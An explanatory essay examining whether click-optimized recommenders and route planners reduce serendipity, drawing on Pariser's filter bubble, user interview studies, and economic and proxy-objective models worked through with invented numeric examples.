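# Do Recommenders and Planning Tools Reduce the Chance Discoveries People Value?

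## What serendipity is and what the charge against optimization says

Serendipity is an unplanned encounter with something that proves worthwhile, such as a song overheard in a café or a bookshop found after a wrong turn. Software now influences many of the situations where such encounters happen. A recommender system selects or ranks items for a user, such as songs, videos, products or news, usually based on records of past behaviour. A planning tool chooses a route, destination or timetable by minimizing time, cost or conflict. Critics argue that tools optimized for measures such as clicks and minutes crowd out unplanned discoveries that no log records.

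The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. Walpole had just spotted a link between two families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms. He compared his luck to a "silly fairy tale" about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity". One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had gone down the road ahead of him, because the grass had been eaten only on the left side, where it was worse. Walpole did not count finding something you are looking for as serendipity. He also thought it took more than luck, since anyone could have seen the grass, but the prince had to work out what it meant.

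Researchers who study recommenders have, since their field began, treated serendipity as something a good recommender might deliver. Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, pointed out that a recommender can be accurate but useless. A program that suggests bananas to every grocery shopper will nearly always be right, since almost everyone buys them, but shoppers have already decided whether they want bananas. They wrote that a serendipitous recommendation "helps the user find a surprisingly interesting item he might not ...".

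They thought collaborative filtering was particularly good at producing serendipity. It predicts a person's tastes from the records of people with similar tastes, whereas a program that matches items by features such as genre or keywords tends to offer items similar to the person's past choices. If two people share forty albums and one of them also loves a certain string quartet, collaborative filtering can recommend the quartet to the other, whatever its genre. Seven years later, critics were blaming personalization for the loss of the serendipity these researchers had hoped it would provide.

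### How the tools choose

A commercial recommender works in a loop. The service logs each user's plays, skips, clicks and minutes watched, which researchers call engagement. Engineers then pick an objective, a quantity for the system to maximize or minimize. For a music service, this might be the probability that a listener plays a song to the end. Training adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its predictions match the logged outcomes as closely as possible. When the listener opens the app, the model scores a large pool of songs and the service shows those with the highest scores. The service logs the listener's reactions for the next round.

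Complete plays are a proxy for enjoyment, which is harder to measure. If a strange song changes what someone listens to next year, but the objective counts only tonight's plays, the song gets no credit for that change.

A route planner may learn its travel times from traffic records, but its goal comes ready-made from the designer. The program treats the map as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road, gives every stretch a cost (typically minutes), and looks for the path with the smallest total:

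cost of a route = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If the main road takes 14 minutes and the way through the market takes 16, the planner returns the main road. The formula has no term for anything the walker might come across in the market, so the two-minute difference decides the route. A calendar tool chooses meeting times in much the same way. It lists the possible slots, adds a penalty for each clash or awkward gap in someone's day, and proposes the slot with the lowest total.

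### One listener and five songs

Researchers use several easily confused terms for what a recommendation can get right or wrong. For example, a listener called Ines mostly plays folk, and any of five songs could come up next.

| Song | Relevant? | Novel? | Unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A folk song she plays every week | Yes | No | No |
| Her favourite singer's new single, which she has not heard yet | Yes | Yes | No |
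| A death metal track she has never heard and cannot stand | No | Yes | Yes |
| A desert blues song by a Malian band unknown to her, which she loves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A disco hit from her school days that she had forgotten and is delighted to hear | Yes | No | Yes |

Relevance is how well an item fits what the user likes or needs. Novelty is how new the item is to her. Unexpectedness is how far it departs from what she, or a simple predictor, would have expected. Novelty is not enough to make the new single serendipitous, because Ines would have found it within a week anyway. Herlocker and colleagues made the same point with a new film by a user's favourite director. The metal track fails because it is not relevant to her. *News Recommender System* (2020), a review of research on news recommenders, gives the similar example of a story that is new to a reader but on a topic that does not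 interest her.

Diversity is a property of a collection of items, not of a single song. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and aggregate diversity is how varied consumption is across all users. One can be high while the other is low. If a thousand listeners all play the same five songs from the table, each has a varied evening, but together they hear only five songs. If each listener instead plays their own favourite on repeat, the population may hear up to a thousand songs even though nobody hears more than one. When a study reports a change in "diversity" without specifying which kind, we can't infer anything about Ines from it.

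Academic definitions of serendipity usually combine relevance, novelty and unexpectedness. Only the desert blues song meets all three criteria, but many people would call the disco hit serendipity too, and researchers' definitions vary. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a survey of recommenders built on generative models, lists one study that defines serendipity as low initial interest followed by high satisfaction, another that wants items "unexpected and diverse", and a third that leaves out both diversity and novelty.

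### What users mean by it

Between July and December 2024, Binst, Michiels and Smets interviewed 17 residents of Belgium who often used services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix for *What Is Serendipity?* (2025). In interviews lasting 13 to 78 minutes, they asked about particular discoveries, what made them interesting and how they came about, and also about recommendations that had gone badly. They analysed the transcripts by grounded theory, which means they built their categories from the material instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They labelled the properties of each story, grouped the labels into larger components and kept interviewing until the scheme stopped changing, with no changes in the last three interviews.

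They concluded that an experience of serendipity has three components, each necessary and together sufficient.

- **Fortuitous:** the user meets the item without intending to. It is also hard to find alone, or unexpected, or it uncovers an interest the user was not aware of.
- **Refreshing:** the item is new to the user, or unlike their usual fare, or it revives an old taste.
- **Enriching:** the item intrigues, inspires, touches or helps the user, or has some good effect on their life, and it does no harm alongside.

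Several conditions can satisfy each component, so quite different episodes count as serendipity. One man bought moccasins that an online clothes shop showed him, a style he would never have looked for, and grew to love them. Another heard a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify's song radio. The music was not unusual for him, since he already liked the genre, but the band led him to others, then to new wave parties and a festival in The Hague that he now attends every year. A woman who normally watched fantasy series came across a documentary about twins on Netflix and became a vegetarian.

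People can find something they like without looking for it and still not experience it as serendipity. One participant came across both *Avatar* and the series *One Piece* by chance and liked both, but only *One Piece* felt like serendipity, because he would have heard about *Avatar* anyway through the hype. By this standard, Ines's disco hit counts as serendipity because it revives an old taste, while her favourite singer's new single does not.

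These components make a good working definition because they cover cases that the academic definition excludes and keep the user's judgment central. But the evidence for them is narrower than "necessary and sufficient" suggests. Ten of the 17 participants were between 20 and 30, none was over 60, and some knew the interviewer. Interviews like these can show which components appear in people's accounts, but not how often serendipity happens. Binst and colleagues also assumed from the outset, rather than found, that the encounter had to be unintentional.

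They also applied that condition more loosely than Walpole would have. One of their cases is an interior architect who was searching Pinterest for a way to open up a garden room and eventually came across one, which Walpole's rule would exclude. In *The Serendiptionnaire*, a follow-up that turns the three components into a questionnaire, Binst and Smets (2026) explain that "unintentional" covers a vague intention or an encounter that diverges from the user's intention. This looser definition is sensible given how people browse, but it counts some half-planned finds as chance.

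### The filter bubble

The best-known version of the charge against personalization is in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), by the American political organizer Eli Pariser. In the mid-1990s Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab had looked forward to the "Daily Me", a newspaper printed in an edition of one. Pariser argued that such a personalized medium had arrived without anyone noticing. On 4 December 2009 Google announced that it would personalize search for everybody, using 57 signals such as a user's location and browser. Facebook, Amazon and Netflix were doing similar things. Their programs extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like. The result is a separate "universe of information" for each user, which Pariser calls a filter bubble.

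Pariser grants that people have always picked media that suited them. He says the filter bubble differs in three ways: each person is alone in it, the filtering is invisible, and people don't choose to enter it the way they choose to buy a partisan magazine.

Most of the harms that worried Pariser were civic, but he also argued that the filter bubble leaves "less room for the chance encounters that bring insight and learning". If Amazon has identified someone as a cookbook buyer, it is unlikely to show them books on metallurgy, although it took both cooking and physics to produce the nonstick pan. At the extreme, a person's past clicks determine what they see, which determines what they click next. He calls this a "you-loop".

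His direct evidence for narrowing is thin. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One saw investment information and the other saw news. This shows that two people got different results, but not that either of them met fewer surprises than before. If everyone's results differ, aggregate diversity may well go up.

The argument about objectives is better. Interviewed for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser called the Like button a poor proxy for what people actually want to see. He also described Netflix's rating predictions as conservative: the system would sooner show a film that you will give four stars than one with an even chance of five stars or one. The arithmetic bears him out. The gamble has an expected rating of (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3, so a system that ranks films by expected rating will put the safe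 four first every time. (Pariser blamed root mean squared error, the yardstick for the predictions. That yardstick rewards predicting the average outcome, and the caution comes from then ranking by averages.)

Whether this caution hurts the viewer depends on how much a bad film matters to her. If it ruins the evening, the safe four-star film is the right choice. If she can switch it off after ten minutes, or if one film she adores is worth several she merely likes, she misses films she would have wanted when they are ranked by average stars.

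The worry has lasted longer than the services Pariser described. VUB, the Brussels university where Smets is a professor, warns in presenting her research that recommendation systems risk locking people into "a digital comfort zone". The same worry applies to planning tools with little change, since a formula that adds up minutes doesn't account for the market street, just as a formula that adds up plays doesn't account for next year's tastes.

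### Four claims in one

The charge sounds like a single complaint, but it contains four claims.

1. People value chance discovery.
2. Optimization reduces it.
3. The loss goes unnoticed because nobody measures it.
4. Systems could be built to keep it.

Each could be true while the others are false. People might prize lucky finds and get more of them from Spotify than they got from the radio. Or recommenders might cut down on surprises, and most users might be glad of it.

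The value of a chance discovery depends on the occasion and on what a person stands to lose. A tourist may welcome the market street that a commuter late for a train would resent. Herlocker and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which users said they were more likely to buy familiar items than novel ones, yet tended to prefer novel ones when the download was free.

Researchers in the field suspected that developers were measuring the wrong thing before the idea of the filter bubble appeared. Herlocker and colleagues warned that the standard test of a recommender, which checks whether it can rediscover a user's past purchases, rewards the most obvious suggestions. Because nobody measured chance discoveries, a loss could have gone unnoticed, but the missing measurements aren't evidence that one occurred, since such discoveries may also have increased or stayed the same.

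The claim that systems could keep serendipity is also older than Pariser's book. Herlocker and colleagues described a simple repair, which divides the probability that this user will like an item by the probability that an average user will like it, and ranks items by the ratio. In an invented example, Ines has a 0.9 chance of liking her favourite singer's single, 0.8 for a current chart hit and 0.5 for the desert blues song, while the average listener's chances are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Ranked by plain probability, the desert blues song comes last. The ratios are 9, 1 and 5, so it now beats the chart hit. The single still comes first, even though Ines would have found it by herself, because the ratio only lowers the rank of items that the average listener would also like.

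### Compared with what?

The claim that optimization reduces chance discovery is incomplete without a stated alternative. Pariser compared it with a human editor, who will run a story about Afghanistan because there is a war on, although few readers click on it. That standard is reasonable for news but much less obvious for music. The alternatives for music include at least the following, and Ines's chances of coming across the desert blues song differ in each.

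Without a recommender, Ines has only a catalogue and a search box, and she will never type the name of a band she has not heard of. A bestseller list gives everyone the same songs, which she can hardly avoid anyway. An editor with adventurous taste might feature the band, but would be choosing for all readers at once, without knowing that Ines likes acoustic guitars. She could flip through the racks at a record shop if she had a free afternoon and lived near one that stocked Malian music. Pariser himself notes that no physical bookshop could hold all 3 million book titles that were active in 1994.

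For designers, another relevant alternative is the same service with a different objective. A recommender could easily produce more happy surprises than a bestseller list and still produce far fewer than it could with a different objective. "Recommenders help people discover things" and "recommenders narrow what people see" may therefore both be right, if the first is relative to a bestseller list and the second is relative to a better recommender.

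The Belgian interviews include both complaints about recommendations and gratitude for them. One man said the recommendations made him feel he was wearing blinkers. The new wave fan was sure he would never have found those bands alone. He was comparing what he found with what he would have found without the software, and the "hard to find alone" condition in Binst and colleagues' definition of serendipity relies on the same comparison. Users who report that kind of serendipity are crediting the software with a find they think they would otherwise have missed. They may be right, but they are guessing, and researchers can observe what people find without the app only through an experiment or a helpful historical accident.

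The effect of recommenders also depends on whether one measures the number of chance discoveries or their share of everything a person encounters. Suppose Ines used to hear 100 songs a week on the radio, 3 of them happy surprises, and now streams 300, 6 of them happy surprises. The number of surprises has doubled but their share has fallen from 3 percent to 2 percent, so a critic of recommenders could cite the share and a defender could cite the number.

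The natural comparison for a route planner is an unaided walk, but few unaided trips are strolls with time to spare. In the Marginalian interview, Pariser advised readers to vary their routines. He recalled a radio interview with a man who looks at new mousetrap designs, and explained that the ordinary trap works so well because mice run the same route over and over. People can fall into the same habit without a route planner. A commuter who has walked the main road every day for ten years will not discover a market off that road by leaving her phone at home, while a planner that sends her around a closed street might take her through the market.

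## Models of how an unmeasured value is lost

The logic behind this charge predates the software. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, started from a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills that appear on tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, so a flat wage would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

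Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest example is a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time, but she can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. The model assumes that the contractor draws on one pool of attention for everything, and that he will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them. It also assumes that a job done without any care is worth nothing, however punctual it is. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, every hour of care costs him part of it, so he stops taking care and the job becomes worthless. Without the bonus, he splits his hours as she asks, so the best bonus is zero.

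In less extreme cases, the best bonus depends on how the two tasks interact. Leaving aside an adjustment for risk, it is:

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost to the worker of adding effort to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of adding effort to the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task. Suppose B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2. If C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks compete for the worker's effort and the best bonus is 0. If the ratio is −0.5, work on one task makes the other easier and the best bonus is 2.

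A recommender's limited resource is slots on a screen rather than effort, and a slot that goes to a safe song can't go to a strange one. The equivalent of a flat wage would be a service that optimizes nothing, which would lose most of the benefit of a recommender. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found a less drastic remedy, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A music service could similarly rank one row of songs for clicks and let editors fill a second row without any click target.

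### A proxy with something missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) applied the argument to software in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world but gives the system an objective that covers only some of them. Increasing any attribute benefits the designer but uses more of a shared resource. The system raises its objective step by step, as far as the resource allows.

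One of their examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. They found that true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

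Their formula is simple enough to work by hand. The table uses an invented starting point and assumes no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective climbs all the way, so nobody who watches only that column has a reason to stop at the midpoint.

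Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its minimum. If any diversity were left, the system could raise its objective by trading a little of it for revenue. They add that this result is unsurprising and not necessarily bad, since the designer might care very little about those attributes.

Their stronger result, that optimization eventually drives true utility below any given level, requires two conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns to each attribute, with a few technical assumptions, guarantee this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The outcome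 in the table changes if diversity and well-being cannot fall below 3. Revenue and engagement quality then stop at 6.4 each, and true utility ends at 18.8, up from 16.

Real listeners often have such a floor. Someone who hears songs at friends' houses, in films and on the radio can't lose all variety, whatever her app plays. The theorem is most worrying for a person who gets nearly all her music from one service. The size of the loss also depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a service that starts with a random or chronological ranking, which is rich in diversity. A service that replaces a bestseller list starts with less diversity, so it can lose less.

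They offer two remedies. The first holds the omitted attributes constant while the system improves the others. The second revises the objective at short intervals so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the margin. They prove that the second remedy raises true utility as long as the system changes the world slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources. Both remedies require somebody to track diversity, which is a problem if it was left out because it was expensive to measure.

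### Clicks against finds

An invented example shows how the loss comes about one slot at a time. A service has a slot to fill for a listener and can put either a familiar or an unfamiliar song in it. She clicks on a familiar song with probability 0.30. She clicks on an unfamiliar one with probability 0.12, and there is also a 0.05 chance that it turns out to be a find, which is worth as much to her as 5 clicks. Her expected value from each is:

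familiar: 0.30

unfamiliar: 0.12 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.37

A system that maximizes clicks fills every slot with familiar songs, because the listener clicks on 30 percent of them and only 12 percent of unfamiliar ones. Over 1,000 slots, she makes 300 clicks and has no finds. With only unfamiliar songs, she would have made 120 clicks and had 50 finds, together worth 370 clicks. A manager who tried the switch would see clicks fall by 60 percent and probably end it within the week.

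Suppose the engineers now credit each find with v clicks. The system switches to unfamiliar songs when 0.12 + 0.05v is greater than 0.30, which happens when v is greater than 3.6. The credit doesn't have to be accurate, since any value above 3.6 produces the better choice. But the system then plays her only unfamiliar songs, while below 3.6 it plays her none. A real listener would get tired of either, so a sensible objective would also need diminishing returns for each kind of song.

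The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If a find is worth only 3 clicks, an unfamiliar song is worth 0.27, and the click-maximizer makes the right choice by luck. Unfamiliar songs are better for her only if the chance of a find multiplied by its worth exceeds 0.18.

Finds are hard to log, so engineers might be tempted to reward unfamiliarity instead, which is easy to log. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows why this is risky. In its central example, a system can reach a goal with a large reward M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective mistakenly gives a reward of just M/20 to a stepping stone, the best policy is to stay there forever. With M at 100 and a thousand steps between visits to the goal, the goal yields an average of about 0.1 per step, while the stepping stone yields 5. Similarly, a recommender rewarded for every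 unfamiliar song could score highly by playing Ines death metal all evening, even if she found nothing she valued.

### Systems trained on behaviour they caused

So far the click probabilities have been fixed and known. In practice, engineers estimate them from logs that the recommender's earlier choices helped to produce. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates what happens when engineers train a recommender on such logs as though users had chosen freely.

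They gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes. At every step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item they had not picked before. Users multiplied how appealing each item looked by a weight that fell with its place in the recommended list, then picked the item with the highest product. An item in tenth place got about 16 percent of the top item's weight, so it had to look more than six times as appealing to be picked over it. The researchers compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one by their attributes and one by the choices of a user's friends. A fourth used matrix factorization, a kind of collaborative filtering that represents each user and item as a short list of numbers. A fifth ordered items at random, and the sixth was an ideal recommender that had access to everyone's true tastes.

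To measure how alike users became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed. If two listeners have each heard ten songs and share five, the index is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. They then compared the index with its value under the ideal recommender.

When each recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, all except the random one made users more alike than ideal, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those who had become most like their neighbours. A preliminary attempt to reweight the training data to account for the recommender's influence raised utility and made users less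 alike. This suggests that part of the problem lies in how engineers interpret the logs, and that they could fix this part without changing the objective.

The simulation is weaker evidence about serendipity. Its index measures how similar users are to each other, so it can't show that any one person's consumption became narrower. Chaney and colleagues also let users foresee, on average, 98 percent of the utility of each item before choosing it, which leaves almost no room for a pleasant surprise like the desert blues song. Their main benchmark is an ideal recommender that no company can build. When they compared random pairs of users instead of similar ones, the popularity ranking made users more alike than any of the personalized recommenders did, so the simulation gives little support to critics who prefer a bestseller list.

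### Tastes that need time

Chaney and colleagues assumed that tastes stay fixed, but a listener can like a song more on the fifth hearing than on the first and find it unbearable on the hundredth. Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto published a model based on this pattern in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that the idea came partly from Spotify, which kept recommending songs Knight had loved at first until he couldn't stand them.

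In the standard economic theory of acquired taste, consuming something makes it more familiar, and more familiarity always means more enjoyment. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* replaces this with an inverted U, in which enjoyment rises as a listener gets used to a style, peaks at moderate familiarity and falls as the style gets stale. A service that logs only engagement can't separate the effects of a song's quality and the listener's familiarity with its style. A listener may skip a song because it is bad or because she hasn't heard enough of that kind of music yet.

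He then considers two ways a curator, human or automatic, can go wrong. The first is to judge results over too short a period, which makes even a curator with the right model of familiarity explore too little. Platforms usually run their tests for weeks or months, but tastes in a genre develop over years, so a three-month test ends before the benefit arrives.

The second is a mistaken model. This curator treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignores how its own past choices affect what listeners enjoy. The result is what he calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the curator's predictions are accurate as long as it does not change its behavior.

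A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose Ines enjoys a style at 3 out of 10 when it is unfamiliar, 8 when she knows it moderately well and 4 when she has heard it too much. Her music service has played so much folk that it now records her enjoyment of folk as 4. It tries desert blues, which is new to her, for a week, records a 3 and returns to folk. From then on, it correctly predicts a 4 every week. If it had stopped playing folk for a while and kept playing desert blues, she could have enjoyed both at 8. The service never collects the data that would reveal this because it never plays the songs in that order.

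According to Dolan, the mistaken curator's exploration rate falls to zero in the model. He also describes a pattern called straddling, in which the curator shows a good item so often that the user tires of it, and a poor item just often enough to confirm that it is poor. The curator never learns that a rest would restore the user's enjoyment of the good item. Knight supported the proofs with simulations of a thousand trials.

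As Knight added more random error to the curator's predictions, listeners' long-run welfare first rose and then fell. Moderate error helps because overplayed songs are played less often and unfamiliar ones get the repeated hearings they need. Too much error discards information about what people like. The benefit is larger with three or more items than with two. Knight also argues that big catalogues make an accurate system worse, because it can rotate through a small set of familiar songs while good unfamiliar ones stay undiscovered.

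Error helps only because the simulated curator is short-sighted or has the wrong model. A patient curator with the right model would rest the folk songs on purpose. Deliberate exploration can also target the most promising songs, which random mistakes can't do. Consistent with this, Knight recommends evaluating over longer periods, modeling familiarity as a product of the platform's own past menus, and exploring more than a short test would justify.

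His main example is hip-hop. He imagines that in 1978 a recommendation algorithm controlled all music discovery and tested early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk. Engagement would have been low, so the algorithm would have dropped the genre, which might never have caught on. But people at the Bronx block parties were already dancing to it, and a personalized recommender could have looked for similar listeners elsewhere. The example is therefore a stronger argument against a single ranking for everyone than against personalization. Human gatekeepers also resisted the genre. By Knight's own account, black radio kept hip-hop at a distance for years, even after its first commercial hit.

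Knight's evidence for the inverted U is older psychological research, which found that pleasure in art and music peaks at intermediate novelty. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) proposes a related theory, in which interest in an item peaks at a middle distance from what a person has consumed before and vanishes at both extremes. The peak is at a greater distance for someone whose recent consumption has been more varied. If so, a narrow feed could reduce a listener's interest in unfamiliar music as well as how much of it she hears. However, the link to recent consumption is one of the theory's axioms, so the proof is not evidence that real people respond this way.

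Experiments on real listeners are starting to appear. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles, either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and recorded their satisfaction after each choice. The best-fitting model included satiation and random exploration that declined over time. People given unfamiliar styles explored more at the beginning, and some exploration continued to the end in both groups. This supports the idea that people learn their tastes by listening and get tired of things. It also complicates Knight's account, in which the curator controls what people hear, because listeners who can choose for themselves partly make up for a recommender that explores too little.

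Changeable tastes also make it harder to say what counts as a loss. Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, simulated listeners whose preferences adapt to whatever they hear, and found that diversity of consumption drops sharply once algorithmic curation passes a threshold. They conclude that people's choices can't reliably show whether a musical culture serves them well, because people adapt to a poor one. This is a good reason not to treat users' contentment as proof that a recommender serves them well. But listeners who grew up with adventurous radio and are glad they did also adapted to what they heard, so we can't tell from this argument alone which group is better off.

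### Sessions that go on too long

The worked example counted every click as a benefit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

In their model every user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and the thoughtful self's preferences are the ones that count. After each item there is a probability q that the thoughtful self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user moves straight on to the next item whether or not the thoughtful self has had enough. The authors call p the content's "moreishness". Each item is worth v to the thoughtful self until it has had enough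 and nothing after that, and every item costs W, the value of doing something else. This gives:

expected utility = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

expected session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part she would rather have skipped. If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app at all. With v at 2 and W at 1, the formulas give:

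| Content | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

When a platform's sessions double from 5 items to 10, the user's benefit may have doubled or disappeared, and the platform can't tell which from session lengths alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the content that maximizes session length leaves the user with exactly zero utility. If the content becomes any more moreish, she quits abruptly, after a long period in which engagement had only risen. They also show that if content gains enough value as it becomes more moreish, engagement and utility rise together for a while,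 but the user's utility is still zero at the point that maximizes engagement.

These models assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The problem comes from treating what users do as what they prefer, so a charity running the same service on the same data could make the same mistake.

This model doesn't include novelty, and it doesn't show that unfamiliar songs are better for people than familiar ones. It is relevant to chance discovery because it suggests that clicks on familiar items may be worth less than they appear. If a third of the familiar clicks in the worked example were worth nothing to the listener, a familiar song would be worth 0.20 instead of 0.30, and unfamiliar songs would be better for her once a find was worth more than 1.6 clicks. But people also click compulsively on unfamiliar things, such as lurid headlines, and accounting for that would shift the comparison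 back toward familiar songs.

### Where the argument breaks down

All of these losses depend on some conflict between the measured value and the omitted one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the conflict disappears when work on one task makes the other easier, and something similar can happen in a recommender. In the model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, an imprecise recommender falls back on the most popular title. As the recommender gets more precise, it shows more viewers the less popular title that suits them best, and they are more likely to watch it. Total viewing rises, and the most popular title's share of it falls. A company that pursued only engagement would then spread its audience across more titles as a side effect, though a suggestion that suits a viewer isn't always a surprise.

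Planners may be another exception, because a tourist who saves ten minutes on the way to a museum can spend them wandering round the neighbourhood. Simulations of city travel can trace which streets a planner sends people down, but they can't show what people do with the time they save.

The argument also fails if finds lead to more use later. Suppose each find in the worked example brings one extra click a month. If the service counts clicks over three months, an unfamiliar song scores 0.12 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.27, below the familiar song's 0.30, but over four months it scores 0.32. A service that maximizes only clicks would then show her the unfamiliar songs, even though serendipity isn't part of its objective. Only live tests of exploration that run long enough can show whether real finds increase later use in this way.

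Even a platform that profits when users discover new tastes may not show them anything obscure. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models a monopolist that must choose one fixed mix of goods without knowing individual tastes. If users underestimate goods they haven't tried, the monopolist gains when they learn more, yet its best mix is biased towards popular goods.

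Models of competing recommenders suggest that competition can favour boring services, contrary to the common reply that a service that plays the same songs all day will lose its listeners to a better one. These models treat recommendation as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a firm chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and each try brings in a payoff and some information. In *Competing Bandits* (2020), two firms face the same bandit problem and learn only from the users who choose them. Fierce competition pushes both firms towards a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks whatever currently looks best, and users end up badly served. When each firm has some users it can count on, it explores more and users do better.

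Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, reach a milder version of this conclusion. In their model, a firm can show a user mainstream content or one of two kinds of niche content, and it learns which niche she prefers only by showing her niche content. In one example, she likes mainstream content 70 percent of the time, the right niche 80 percent and, by implication, the wrong niche 20 percent. A firm that cares only about the next recommendation will show her a niche if it is at least 83 percent sure that niche is the right one. By their formula, a monopolist that also values what it learns needs to be only about 58 percent sure.

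Competition moves firms back towards mainstream content. A user who can leave won't tolerate experiments for the sake of better recommendations later unless she is patient, so competing firms have to match their exploration to her patience rather than their own. Cao and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a monopolist may show an impatient user more niche content than is good for her, while a forward-looking algorithm always benefits users when firms compete.

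Their users never get tired of anything, though. If people get bored quickly and notice why, apps that bore them might still lose users to competitors. Knight's listeners get bored slowly, and a listener who has tired of folk music might blame the music or herself before she blames the app.

### What the models leave open

A model can show that a loss is possible and under what conditions, but not how often users of a real service have finds or what those finds are worth to them. In the worked example, lowering the value of a find from 5 clicks to 3 was enough to reverse the answer.

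Real services also match the curators in the models only loosely. Many combine clicks with other signals, and their engineers revise the objective when something looks wrong, which is roughly the interactive remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Cao and colleagues note that YouTube has been developing algorithms meant to maximize users' long-term satisfaction. If those algorithms work as intended, the short-sighted curator is a poor model of YouTube.

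Knight's model would be especially hard to test. Dolan points out that it uses no data from human listeners, and that an experiment would have to run for years to follow a full cycle of getting to know a style and tiring of it. One alternative he mentions is to search streaming records for signs that people burned out on music faster once precise targeting arrived. But other things changed in the same years, including catalogue size and listening hours.

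## Can serendipity be measured?

Researchers have published serendipity scores for recommenders since 2007, so part of the charge, that chance discovery disappears unnoticed because nobody measures it, is wrong if taken literally. There are now too many scores. In *Uncovering Recommendation Serendipity with Objective Data-driven Factor Investigation*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 130 articles and found six ways of calculating "unexpectedness" alone. The same rare item could count as unexpected in one article and novel in another.

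A better complaint is that the scores miss what people experience. Kotkov, Veijalainen and Wang noted in *Challenges of Serendipity in Recommender Systems* (2016) that serendipity has an emotional side, which click logs don't record.

### The standard formula

Most of these scores are offline metrics, which researchers compute from stored records without asking users. The researchers hide part of each user's history, give the recommender the rest, and usually count a recommended item as useful if it appears in the hidden part.

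Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach proposed the best-known serendipity formula in 2010. It starts with a simple predictor, often one that suggests whatever is most popular. According to *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026), an item counts as unexpected if the simple predictor doesn't recommend it. The researcher removes the predictable items from the recommender's list and counts how many of the rest are useful.

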